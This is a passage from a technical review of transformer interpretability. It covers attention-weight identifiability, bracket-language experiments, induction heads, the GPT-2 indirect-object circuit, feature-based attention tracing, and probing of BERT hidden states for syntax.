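Their main proposal, "efficient attention", removes only changes that leave both the output and the sum of the weights unchanged. They argue that the result is always a probability distribution, and they are right that it sums to one. In the example, (0, 1, 0) and (0.5, 0, 0.5) both become (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which sums to one and gives an output of 2. The projection is also easy to calculate, although Sun and Marasović had already calculated effective attention in a similar way.

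However, the proof that efficient attention is never negative is wrong. With the same values of 1, 2 and 3, the weights (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) become about (0.758, 0.333, −0.092). The proof starts with two tokens and tries to extend the result one token at a time by leaving out the last weight. But the remaining weights generally do not sum to one, so the result for fewer tokens does not apply to them. Efficient attention is therefore not guaranteed to be a probability distribution. *On Identifiability in Transformers* had already considered this projection and found it unclear how to interpret.

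Naim and Asher experimented on the simple classifiers from the 2019 dispute. Replacing the weights with efficient attention barely changed the predictions, as the algebra requires. Replacing each weight $\alpha$ with $1 - \alpha$ before the projection changed them far more. This supports their broader claim that an attention layer's output can affect the prediction. It does not show that the largest weight marks the most important word. They also found efficient attention to be rather uniform in practice, which makes it harder to use for identifying that word.

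The core of the rank argument therefore holds, but it applies more narrowly than it first appeared to. For long texts, part of a position's weights has no effect on the head's output. It is still unknown how many of the alternative weight patterns a real head could produce across all positions.

### A language of brackets

The rank argument is about one head and one text. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, asked which attention patterns a whole model can use to solve a task. They call a method "myopic" if it examines one component at a time, such as a single attention map or weight matrix.

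Wen and colleagues studied Dyck languages, which consist of strings of correctly nested brackets of several types, such as "[()]" but not "([)]". They limited the depth, which is the number of brackets open at any point, to a maximum $D$. The model is given the start of a string and predicts the next bracket. To predict a closing bracket correctly, it must identify the last opening bracket that is still unmatched. After "([]", that bracket is "(", so the only closing bracket allowed is ")".

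A programmer would solve this with a stack, adding each opening bracket to the top of a list and removing it when its partner arrives. The last unmatched bracket is always on top. In a stack-like attention map, each closing bracket puts its weight on the bracket that would now be on top of the stack.

Ebrahimi, Gelda and Zhang (2020), in *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?*, found this pattern in two-layer models with a special symbol at the start of each string. They counted a model as compatible with a stack if, for each relevant closing bracket, at least one head put its largest weight on the right bracket. Models with the start symbol were perfectly compatible on strings of the lengths used in training. With two bracket types, models without the symbol had almost no compatibility, but their output was still close to perfect on those lengths. On strings of 76 to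 100 brackets, they got 14.5% correct, compared with 93.3% for models with the symbol.

*Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* (2021) then gave a theoretical construction in which the first layer uses uniform attention to count the depth and a head in the second layer finds the bracket at the matching depth. Together, these results made the stack-like pattern look like the natural solution.

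### Why matched pairs have to cancel

Wen and colleagues analysed two-layer models whose first layer outputs only the type and depth of each bracket. They proved that, under mild conditions, such a model can predict optimally on strings of every length only if it meets what they call the balance condition. When a closing bracket looks back at a matched pair, the difference between its raw scores for the two halves must be the same whichever closing bracket is looking. In symbols,

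$$(e_o - e_c)^{\top}\, W_K^{\top} W_Q\, (e_q - e_{q'}) = 0 .$$

Here $e_o$ and $e_c$ are the first layer's vectors for the opening and closing brackets of a matched pair, and $e_q$ and $e_{q'}$ are the vectors for any two closing brackets that attend to earlier positions while at least one bracket is still open. The second layer's key and query matrices are $W_K$ and $W_Q$.

The proof inserts matched pairs into a string. Adding "[]" somewhere in the middle must not change the prediction, since a matched pair has no bearing on what comes next. Suppose the original brackets contribute a vector $v$ to the second layer's attention output, before normalisation, and each inserted pair contributes $u$. After $\beta$ insertions, normalisation gives

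$$\frac{v + \beta u}{\lVert v + \beta u \rVert} .$$

If $u$ is not zero, this approaches $u / \lVert u \rVert$ as $\beta$ grows, and the contribution of $v$ vanishes. But only $v$ contains the type of the last unmatched bracket, so the model would eventually lose the information it needs. The two halves of a pair must therefore cancel exactly. If a closing bracket gives the opening half twice as much weight as the closing half, the closing half's value vector must be twice as long and point the opposite way. The value vectors do not depend on which bracket attends to them, so the ratio between the two weights can't depend on it either, which is the balance condition.

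Uniform attention satisfies the condition, because if all raw scores are zero, their differences are zero too. A model can therefore meet the condition without focusing on the top of the stack. To solve the task this way, the model gives the two brackets in each pair opposite value vectors, with a separate direction for each combination of bracket type and depth. In "([]", the vectors for the square brackets cancel, so the average contains only those for "(" and the start symbol. The residual connection supplies the current depth, which is 1, and the feed-forward block looks up which type of bracket is still open at that depth. The first layer can also compute the depth with uniform attention, by counting opening brackets as +1 and closing brackets as −1.

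The attention map of such a model would be the same for every string of a given length, so it would contain no information about the brackets. The later computation has to do more, so the theoretical construction uses a feed-forward block with six layers, compared with two in an ordinary transformer. In practice, models that Wen and colleagues trained with attention fixed at uniform reached over 99% accuracy.

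### What trained models learned

Because training may never find a solution that exists, Wen and colleagues trained ordinary two-layer models with one head per layer on strings of fewer than 28 brackets, with two bracket types and a maximum depth of four. The models had to predict a closing bracket from everything before it. All of them reached at least 97% accuracy, but their second-layer attention maps were usually not stack-like.

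The maps also differed between models with the same design but different random starting values. Wen and colleagues measured the distance between two maps by summing the squared differences between their weights. For one test string, the average distance across 40 starting values was 2.20 with position information and 2.27 without it, compared with 2.85 for completely random maps. The average fell to 0.24 when they fixed the first layer to supply only type and depth, so a more constrained design can lead to much more consistent attention. This measure shows how much the models differ from each other, but not how far each one is from a stack. The paper relies on drawings of example maps to show the latter.

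They also found the opposite problem, attention that looks meaningful but isn't. They trained a one-layer model to copy its input, which it did with over 90% accuracy. Its attention map seemed to pick out closing brackets, a pattern unrelated to copying. The residual connection already carries each bracket forward, so the model could do the task without attention.

The 97% figure applies only to strings like those in training. On strings of 400 to 500 brackets, accuracy was far from perfect, so the models had not learned a fully general method. Wen and colleagues then penalised models during training when adding matched pairs to the start of a string changed the output. This made attention more balanced and improved accuracy on long strings. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) notes that unbalanced attention is enough for bounded depth but may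 eventually harm performance on longer inputs. However, balanced attention need not be stack-like, as the uniform solution shows.

More recent experiments did find the stack-like pattern. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer models with one head per layer on 20 bracket types and a maximum depth of 10. In the second layer, closing brackets put between 0.98 and 0.997 of their weight on the correct opening bracket, and this was stable across random seeds. The models clearly depended on this connection. On harder versions of the task, blocking it reduced accuracy on distant pairs by 96.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for blocking a random connection.

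The two studies may disagree because their tasks differed in difficulty. The cancelling solution needs a separate direction for each combination of bracket type and depth. The main experiments of Wen and colleagues had eight combinations, which fit easily into vectors of 50 numbers. Sharma and colleagues used 20 types and a depth of 10, which gives 200 combinations, too many for their vectors of 64 numbers or fewer. Looking up a single bracket may therefore have been easier to learn.

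Even so, models with the same design did not always learn the same solution. Sharma and colleagues also trained four models, differing only in their random seed, to make a verb agree with its subject. All four were over 99% accurate, but blocking the verb's attention to the subject in the second layer reduced only three of them to chance.

### How far the bracket results reach

Wen and colleagues argue that their conclusion extends to larger models, because a wider model can contain the same solution and extra layers can pass their input on unchanged. This shows that larger models have at least as many possible solutions, but not which ones they learn. Training on natural language might favour interpretable heads, which Wen and colleagues do not rule out. Bracket strings also have a single correct rule, whereas a language model has to combine many kinds of information.

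Some of the mathematics also depends on where the layer applies normalisation. Wen and colleagues normalise the attention output before adding the residual connection. If normalisation comes after the addition, as in what they call the standard GPT architecture, a similar balance condition is still necessary but not sufficient for strings of every length, because the matched pairs cancel and the remaining signal shrinks relative to the residual connection as the string grows. In their experiments, models with this design still learned the bounded task and had similarly uninterpretable attention maps.

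A further theorem applies to weight matrices instead of attention maps. For any one matrix chosen in a sufficiently large random transformer, one can remove individual weights in two different ways to get models that share that matrix but compute different functions, so inspecting it alone could not tell them apart. Like the bracket results, this is a limit on reading one component in isolation.

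Wen and colleagues explicitly exempt circuit analysis, which studies how several components of a particular model work together. Circuits can be ambiguous too. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found that several circuits can replicate the same model's behaviour. However, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that structurally different circuits can implement the same computation.

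## When are attention patterns good evidence?

Attention patterns are good evidence when they lead to a specific guess about what a head does and an experiment confirms it. Even a small GPT-style model has 144 heads, and nobody can test every function each might have. An attention map narrows the search by showing which tokens a head connects. Kadem and Zheng, who require interventions for any causal claim, still recommend attention maps as a source of hypotheses. The two best-known discoveries made this way are induction heads and a circuit in GPT-2 that completes a sentence with the right name.

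### Where a head looks and what it moves

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, divided each head into two parts. The query and key matrices decide where the head looks, and the value and output matrices decide what it moves. If $x_i$ is the hidden state at position $i$, written as a row, then the raw score and the vector that position $j$ contributes to position $i$ are

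$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i\,(W_Q W_K^{\top})\,x_j^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad y_{ij} = \alpha_{ij}\; x_j\,(W_V W_O).$$

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Locate, Steer, and Improve* that this division lets researchers sort heads by role. An attention map gives only $\alpha_{ij}$, so it shows where a head attends but not what $W_V W_O$ does with the information there. It also doesn't show why the head attends there, because the score depends on everything in the two hidden states, including what earlier heads added to them.

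### Induction heads

Suppose a text contains the tokens A B, then other material, then A again. An induction head makes the model more likely to continue with B. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe how two heads in different layers do this:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head always puts its weight on the token just before the current one. At B, it adds information about A to the hidden state.
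2. In a later layer, the induction head's query at the second A matches the keys of positions that follow an A, so the head puts its weight on B.
3. The induction head's value and output matrices copy B, which raises the model's score for B as the next token.

The induction head's map shows only a link from the second A to B. That link is hard to explain from the map alone, since A and B may be unrelated words. The induction head attends to B because the other head has added information about A to the hidden state there. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a second mechanism that produces the same link in the map. An earlier head finds the first A and passes its position to the second A, and the induction head then attends to the position after the first A.

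Olsson and colleagues test for induction heads with a random sequence of tokens that then repeats. A head counts if, during the repeat, it puts its weight on the token that followed the current token the first time and raises that token's score. An attention map can confirm where the weight goes, but not the effect on the score. Using random tokens rules out the possibility that the head just links words that often occur together.

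Olsson and colleagues suspected that induction heads produce much of in-context learning, which they define as models predicting later tokens in a text better than earlier ones. They measured it as the difference in prediction error between the 50th and the 500th token. Induction heads formed abruptly, after the models had trained on roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, and in the same period the difference grew from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (a unit of prediction error). The models also got worse at some predictions. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, "Mrs Dursley" occurs twice before the first "Mrs Potter", and after the change the models were more likely to wrongly predict "Dursley" at that point.

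Two changes at the same time may have a common cause, so Olsson and colleagues also altered the design of the models. A model with one layer has no earlier layer for a previous-token head. It forms no induction heads, and its in-context learning stays weak. They let each head blend a token's key with the key of the token before it, using a learned number $a$:

$$k'_j = \sigma(a)\,k_j + (1 - \sigma(a))\,k_{j-1}.$$

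Here $\sigma$ keeps the blending factor between 0 and 1. With this change, a single layer is enough for an induction head. In-context learning then improved in one-layer models too, and earlier in training for deeper ones.

The most direct evidence comes from ablation. Olsson and colleagues found that in small models without feed-forward blocks, almost all in-context learning appeared to come from induction heads. They did no ablations on their largest models, which had up to 13 billion parameters, and they call the evidence there correlational. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) later removed all the induction heads from three models that had to learn patterns in made-up token sequences. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and the one with 3 billion did much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same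 number of randomly chosen other heads made little difference.

The name "induction head" describes how a head behaves in one test, and a head that fits the definition may also do other things. Olsson and colleagues gave their largest model lists with entries such as "March fish: 0" and "gray pineapple: 3", where the number depends on the types of the two words. One induction head put about 65% of its attention weight on earlier examples of the right category.

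### The circuit for indirect objects

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is the indirect object, "Mary", and one way to find it is to rule out the name that occurs twice. The model's score for the right name was on average 3.56 higher than its score for the wrong one. A difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John". The model preferred the right name in 99.3% of the sentences. (*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports only 79.7% accuracy for the same model, probably because it required the right name to beat every other token as well.)

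Wang and colleagues mainly used path patching, a form of activation patching. In activation patching, researchers run a model on two inputs, copy a component's output from one run into the other, and measure how the answer changes. Path patching changes only what one head sends to a chosen later component and holds the other heads fixed. They took the replacement outputs from sentences with the same structure but three unrelated names, which have no single right answer. If the score difference fell, the head had supplied information that the model used. They worked backwards from the prediction, usually finding the heads that mattered by patching and then using attention maps to form hypotheses about what those heads did.

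Patching three late heads at the final word, "to", lowered the score difference sharply. These heads put an average weight of 0.59 on "Mary", which suggested that they copy the name they attend to. To check this, Wang and colleagues applied the heads' value and output matrices directly to the hidden states of names. In more than 95% of cases, the same name was among the five highest-scoring output tokens, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They called these heads name movers.

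Patching two other late heads raised the score difference, so these heads normally work against the right answer. They attend to names just as the name movers do, but they lower the score of the name they attend to. Someone with only the attention maps would have concluded that all five heads help the model say "Mary".

Wang and colleagues next asked why the name movers attend to "Mary" rather than "John". By patching the inputs to the name movers' queries, they found four heads in earlier layers that put an average weight of 0.51 on the second "John". When they patched these heads, the name movers put more weight on the first "John" and less on "Mary", which shows that the four heads steer the name movers away from "John". From the attention map alone, one might have guessed that the four heads pass on "John" as a possible answer.

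They do so with two kinds of information, the name itself and the position of its first occurrence. Wang and colleagues separated the two by patching in outputs from sentences with other names or a different order of names. The score difference was approximately

$$2.31\,P + 0.99\,T .$$

$P$ is 1 if the information about position is correct and −1 if it points to "Mary". $T$ is 1 for the correct name, 0 for a random one and −1 for "Mary". Position matters more than the name. When both were reversed, the score difference was −3.16, so the model now scored "John" much higher than "Mary". An attention map cannot separate position information from name information because both pass along the same link.

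Patching then identified four heads that supply these heads with information at the second "John". Two attend to the first "John", and the other two attend to the word after it, "went", as an induction head would. Path patching showed that the induction heads' keys depend on two previous-token heads, and found no significant sign of the alternative mechanism that Olsson and colleagues had described for GPT-2. Giving all four heads' outputs the wrong position had at least 88% of the effect of patching the later heads directly, while changing the names but keeping the positions had less than 8%. On a repeated random sequence, the induction heads would help the model predict the word they attend to, but here they mainly mark where the first "John" is.

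The full circuit has 26 heads. When Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every other head with its average, the circuit kept 87% of the score difference. But when they removed all three name movers from the complete model, the difference fell by only 5%, because other heads compensated. A researcher who relied on ablation alone would have dismissed the name movers as unimportant.

The circuit is still incomplete. Wang and colleagues found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the complete model differently, with a gap of up to 3.09, almost as large as the original score difference. They also did not explain the feed-forward blocks, although the model could not do the task without the ones after the first layer.

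### Tracing why a head looks where it does

Wang and colleagues needed a new experiment for each guess about why a head looked at a word. Researchers at Anthropic found a more direct method. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, split each hidden state into features, which are directions that stand for recognizable properties, such as being the name of an aunt or uncle. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rebuild hidden states from a small number of active features. If feature $a$ has direction $u_a$ and strength $z_{ia}$ at position $i$, the raw score becomes a sum over pairs of features:

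$$s_{ij} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}} \sum_{a,b} z_{ia}\, z_{jb}\; u_a\,(W_Q W_K^{\top})\,u_b^{\top}.$$

The largest terms show which property at one position made the head attend to which property at the other. The sum is approximate because the features do not capture everything in a hidden state.

In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku was given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" and continued with "Sally". Anthropic's earlier tracing method treated attention weights as fixed, so it could show only that the model predicted "Sally" because it had attended to the earlier "Sally". The new method showed that the relevant heads respond to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When Kamath and colleagues removed the aunt-and-uncle feature from the keys of about 3 to 10% of the model's heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted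 common names for aunts instead.

In a second example, the model answered "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues found that one group of heads attends from the colour to "banana" when the two fit together, and another group does so when they clash. They had expected the model to work out the colour of a banana and compare it with the colour in the question. Weakening the "yellow" feature and adding a "red" one in the heads' queries changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". Attention from "yellow" to "banana" therefore doesn't show whether the model treats the statement as true unless one knows which kind of head it comes from.

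The method explains raw scores, but an attention weight also depends on the scores of all the other positions, so Kamath and colleagues still have to search by hand for why a head did not attend elsewhere. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, they found that heads attend to a feature that marks the correct answer, and they could change the model's choice by moving that feature to another option. They could not fully trace how the model had identified the correct answer.

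### Checking maps against outside facts

Attention patterns can be tested on proteins without relying on anyone's intuition about language. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, so amino acids far apart in the chain can end up close together. In *BERTology Meets Biology*, Vig, Madani and colleagues (2020) examined five transformers that had learned to predict amino acids from sequences, with no information about shape. They counted two amino acids as in contact if they were within 8 angstroms (0.8 nanometres) of each other in the folded protein and at least six positions apart in the chain.

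Only 1.3% of pairs in the data were in contact. For the best head in each model, 44.5% to 63.2% of the pairs it connected with a weight above 0.3 were in contact. Vig and colleagues also examined binding sites, where a protein attaches to other molecules. These make up 4.8% of positions, but in one model 22 heads put more than half of their strong weights on them. In the weakest model, the best head put only 15.1% of its strong weights on them.

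Vig and colleagues checked that the results were statistically significant, allowing for the number of heads they had searched, and compared them with results from randomly shuffled weights. A rule that picks amino acids at a fixed distance would have been a harder comparison, because contacts may be more common at some distances than at others, but such a rule seems unlikely to explain a rise from 1.3% to 63.2%. The maps therefore contain information about the shape of proteins. The analysis, which Vig and colleagues call "purely associative", does not show whether the models use that information to make their predictions.

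In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) studied StarCoder2 models with 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters as they filled gaps in Java files, a task whose output can be checked for correctness. They trained an image model on 72 million attention maps, then used it to group each head's maps by visual similarity. As a baseline, they gave the code models random tokens. Recurring square shapes disappeared from the maps, but at least one diagonal pattern remained, so a diagonal is weaker evidence than a square that a head is processing the code meaningfully.

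Katzy and colleagues then trained a classifier to predict from these groups whether a completion was right. Half of the completions were right, so guessing would score 50%. The classifier scored 55% to 60% on several tasks and just over 70% on its best one, predicting the end of a line. So for most tasks, the maps contained only a little information about whether the model would succeed.

Katzy and colleagues then removed some of the heads the classifier relied on most and tested the model on 1,000 completions it had got right and 1,000 it had got wrong. This led to a net gain of up to 271 right answers, or 13.6% of the 2,000 completions, but removing too many of these heads made every right answer wrong. Removing random heads made performance decline gradually. The improvement appeared whether the removed heads had patterns associated with wrong answers or with right ones, so the patterns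 could be used to find influential heads but not to tell whether those heads helped. The gain would also be different in ordinary use, where the model's answers are not split evenly between right and wrong.

### What a pattern needs to count as evidence

An attention pattern should lead to a prediction that could turn out to be false. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, describe a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that seems to find whatever content the model is about to repeat. Every example they examined fitted this idea, but they admit they have no description precise enough to test. They did better with a head that connects places and people. They guessed that it picks out whatever does not belong, and tested this with 185 sentences that each place five cities in one country, although one city is foreign. In 98% of them, the head attended more strongly from the country's name to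 the foreign city than to any of the other cities.

A baseline shows how often the same result would occur without the supposed mechanism. If the head had chosen among the five cities at random, the foreign one would have come first in about 20% of the sentences. The choice of baseline matters a lot, as the fixed-distance rule showed for heads that track grammar.

A claim about what the model relies on must also be tested with an intervention that matches the claim. In a text about a trip to Zambia, the same head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a" with a weight of 0.87. The words alone do not reveal that an earlier head had added information about Zambia at that "a". When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. With 51 other African countries, the median weight was 0.27, which fits their guess but also shows that "Ivory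 Coast" was an unusually strong case. This experiment helps explain why the head attends to "a". Testing whether the model's prediction depends on this would require changing the head's output and measuring the prediction, as Wang and colleagues did with the name movers.

Finally, the prediction should hold for inputs other than those that suggested it. Another head in Luger and colleagues' study connects the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776" in 1776. The examples suggested that it did this for every year from 1000 to 1999, but when the researchers tested each year, the head responded strongly only up to 1986.

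Wang and colleagues used their circuit to predict where GPT-2 small would fail. Since the model finds the right name by ruling out the repeated one, repeating both names should cause errors. They added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before "John gave a bottle of milk to", and the model ranked the wrong name higher in 23% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors. They concede that someone could have found these failures without knowing the circuit. The heads that normally attend to the second "John" also attended to the second "Mary", which their account of the circuit does not cover.

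## What did probing of hidden states establish?

Probing established that BERT's hidden states contain a lot of information about grammar, in a form that a simple trained model can extract. On newspaper sentences, one probe recovered about 80% of the links in the grammatical tree, and no single attention head came close to that. It is harder to tell how much of a probe's score comes from the hidden states rather than from the probe's own training.

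### How researchers train and score a probe

Researchers run a finished model on sentences that linguists have annotated and save the hidden states. The probe they train on them is often a linear classifier:

$$p(y \mid h) = \text{softmax}(Wh + b).$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state of one word and $y$ is a label such as "noun". Training adjusts only $W$ and $b$. The score is usually the share of words labeled correctly in sentences not used in training.

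A probe's score has to be compared with a baseline. *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations* (Liu, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) used GloVe, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. A linear probe on BERT-base's best layer identified parts of speech in newspaper text with 96.95% accuracy, but a linear probe on GloVe vectors reached 90.49%, because most words have one usual part of speech. Context mattered much more for dividing sentences into short phrases, where BERT-base scored 92.64 and GloVe scored 62.28.

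### Finding sentence trees with the structural probe

The best-known probe looks for whole dependency trees. The blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* explains it with the sentence "The chef who went to the store was out of food". In the tree, "was" has a direct link to "chef", although six positions separate the two words. The neighbouring word "store" is four links away from "was":

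$$\text{was} - \text{chef} - \text{went} - \text{to} - \text{store}.$$

If one knows the number of links between every pair of words, one can rebuild the tree by connecting all pairs at distance 1. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, therefore looked for these distances in the hidden states. Because a hidden state has to represent much more than grammar, their probe first multiplies it by a learned matrix $B$ and then computes the squared distance between two words:

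$$d_B(h_i, h_j)^2 = \big(B(h_i - h_j)\big)^{\top}\big(B(h_i - h_j)\big).$$

Squared distances between words can exactly match their distances in a tree if every link is a step of length 1 at right angles to all the others. For example, if "was" is at (0, 0, 0, 0), "chef" could be at (1, 0, 0, 0), "went" at (1, 1, 0, 0), "to" at (1, 1, 1, 0) and "store" at (1, 1, 1, 1). The squared distance from "was" to "store" is then 4, the number of links between them in the tree.

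Training chooses the $B$ that brings the squared distances as close as possible to the number of links $d_T$ in the annotated trees, where $|s|$ is the number of words in sentence $s$:

$$\min_B \sum_{s} \frac{1}{|s|^2} \sum_{i,j} \Big|\, d_T(w_i, w_j) - d_B(h_i, h_j)^2 \Big| .$$

For a new sentence, Hewitt and Manning computed the distance between every pair of words and took the minimum spanning tree, the tree that connects every word with the smallest total distance. They scored it by its undirected unlabeled attachment score (UUAS), the percentage of correct links regardless of which word is the parent. The table gives the scores on Wall Street Journal sentences. ELMo is a recurrent language model released shortly before BERT.

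| Source of the tree | UUAS |
|---|---|
| Linking each word to the next | 48.9 |
| Probe on ELMo's word vectors, without context | 26.8 |
| Probe on the same vectors after an untrained recurrent layer | 59.8 |
| Probe on ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 |
| Probe on BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 |
| Probe on BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 |

The baselines show that the probe cannot learn to parse from just any set of word vectors. It also needed few dimensions, since its scores did not improve when $B$ mapped the hidden states to more than 64 or 128. A second version of the probe predicted each word's depth in the tree from the length of $Bh$. Using layer 16 of BERT-large, it picked the right root in 90.1% of sentences.

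Trees from single attention maps, by contrast, had been only slightly better than linking neighbouring words. The difference is partly due to the methods. Hewitt and Manning trained their probe on annotated trees, while Htut and colleagues extracted trees from the maps without any training. Clark and colleagues trained a classifier that combined all the maps with GloVe vectors. It scored 77%, much closer to the probe, even though it also had to predict the direction of each link.

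### Which layers hold which information?

In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) used eight labelling tasks to study where in BERT a probe first finds each kind of information. The probe received the hidden states of one or two marked stretches of text and had to predict a label, such as the grammatical relation between two stretches.

For each task, Tenney and colleagues trained a series of probes. One saw only layer 0, which holds the word vectors before any attention. The next saw layers 0 and 1, and so on to the top. If $\Delta_\ell$ is the improvement from adding layer $\ell$, the "expected layer" is

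$$\bar{E} = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell\,\Delta_\ell}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Delta_\ell} .$$

They also let a probe use all layers at once and recorded how much weight it learned to give each one. By both measures, the tasks followed the same order from lower to higher layers as in a traditional language-processing system: parts of speech, phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and finally coreference. BERT-base and BERT-large showed the same general order.

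These are averages, however, and can hide how the gains are distributed across layers. If only layers 2 and 8 improve the score, by 10 and 5 points respectively, the expected layer is 4, even though layer 4 adds nothing. In BERT-large, most improvements came in layers 1 to 7, because simple cues settle many cases, but the learned weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Some semantic tasks had no clear location.

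Individual sentences also departed from the order. In "he smoked Toronto in the playoffs", the probes for the early layers labelled "Toronto" as a place. The probes for later layers labelled it as an organization, the sports team, after the probes for semantic roles had identified it as what was "smoked". Tenney and colleagues describe this as the model revising its decision. But they trained a separate probe for each depth, so the change shows only that deeper layers add information that favours the right label.

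Liu and colleagues reached a different conclusion after probing transformers one layer at a time on 17 tasks. The best layer varied by task and was usually near the middle. They doubted that higher layers specialize in higher-level meaning, and thought it more likely that some semantic information ends up there because it happens to help predict words.

The two sets of results are easier to reconcile than their explanations, because a task can have its best single layer in the middle of the network even if its first large improvement comes much earlier. The structural probe also did best in the middle, at layer 7 of the 12-layer model and layers 15 and 16 of the 24-layer model. This peak depends on the method. *Derivational Probing* (2025) found that BERT's tree scores levelled off around the middle layers but did not fall afterwards, probably because its probe used a weighted average of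 all layers up to the one under study. The evidence supports a rough tendency for grammar to become readable before coreference, but not a fixed sequence of processing steps.

### How much of the score belongs to the probe?

A more powerful probe can get a much higher score from the same hidden states. Liu and colleagues trained probes to predict the type of phrase three levels above a word in the annotated sentence tree from ELMo's hidden state for that word. A linear probe scored 67.5, a small neural network 78.8, and a probe with its own recurrent layer 85.0. The hidden states were the same each time, so the scores cannot depend only on the grammatical information in them.

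Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to detect probes that learn the task themselves. A control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random label and keeps it fixed, so that "dog" might always have label 17. The labels have nothing to do with language, and a probe can get them right only by memorizing which word has which label. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

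$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

Suppose two probes both identify 97% of parts of speech, but one gets 70% on the control task and the other 93%. Their selectivity, the gap between the two scores, is 27 points for the first and 4 for the second. The second probe could have reached 97% largely by memorizing words, so its score is weaker evidence about the hidden states. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were usually more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy. They also found that ELMo's first layer gave slightly better accuracy on parts of speech but much worse selectivity than its second, so ranking layers by accuracy alone can be misleading.

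Pimentel and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, objected to the preference for simple probes. If the aim is to measure how much information the hidden states contain about a property, a weak probe just gives a worse estimate, and researchers should use the best probe they can find. But this leads to an awkward result. The model computes its hidden states $R$ from the sentence $S$ alone, so they cannot contain more information about a grammatical property $Y$ than the sentence does:

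$$I(Y; R) \le I(Y; S).$$

$I$ is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If no two sentences produce the same hidden states, the two sides are equal, and even a network with random weights could preserve all the information. Finding that BERT "contains" syntax in this strict sense therefore doesn't show what it learned. Training can, however, change how easily a probe extracts the syntax.

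Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured that ease directly. Imagine that a sender and a receiver both have the hidden states, but only the sender has the labels. How many bits does the sender need to transmit them? In one version, the sender transmits the first $t_1$ labels without any help, at $\log_2 K$ bits each for $K$ possible labels. Both sides then train the same probe on these labels, use its predictions to shorten the next block, retrain on everything so far, and continue:

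$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{m-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid h_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big).$$

$\theta_i$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ labels, and $m$ is the number of blocks. With 16 possible labels, each one takes 4 bits to encode at first. Once the probe gives the right label a probability of 0.5, encoding it takes 1 bit, and at 0.99 it takes about 0.015 bits. A probe that needs many examples to learn uses more bits in the early blocks, even if its final accuracy is excellent. The total number of bits therefore separates real labels from random ones that a probe can only memorize, and Voita and Titov found it more stable than accuracy when they changed the probe's settings.

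### Trees without a trained probe

Another solution is to use no trained probe. *Perturbed Masking* (2020) replaces a word with BERT's blank marker and records the hidden state at that position. It then also blanks out a second word and measures how far the first position's hidden state moves. A large change means BERT used the second word to represent the first position. Repeating this for every pair of words gives a table of influences, which a standard parsing algorithm turns into a tree.

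Because this method uses no annotated trees, any grammar in the trees it produces must come from BERT or from the parsing algorithm. These trees were only modestly better than a chain of neighbouring words when the direction of each link had to be right. They beat the chain by 12.2 points when direction was ignored, and by 28.4 points on a more lenient measure that also accepts a word's grandparent in place of its parent. The method can thus identify which words belong together from BERT's hidden states without training on trees, but much of the structural probe's accuracy probably depends on such training.

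### Nonsense words and long distances

A probe may also rely on word meanings. "Dog" and "bark" are likely to be subject and verb wherever they appear in a sentence, so a probe could link them without using any grammar. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, trained probes on ordinary sentences and tested them on sentences in which invented words replaced many of the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. The invented words kept regular English endings, and the syntax trees stayed the same.

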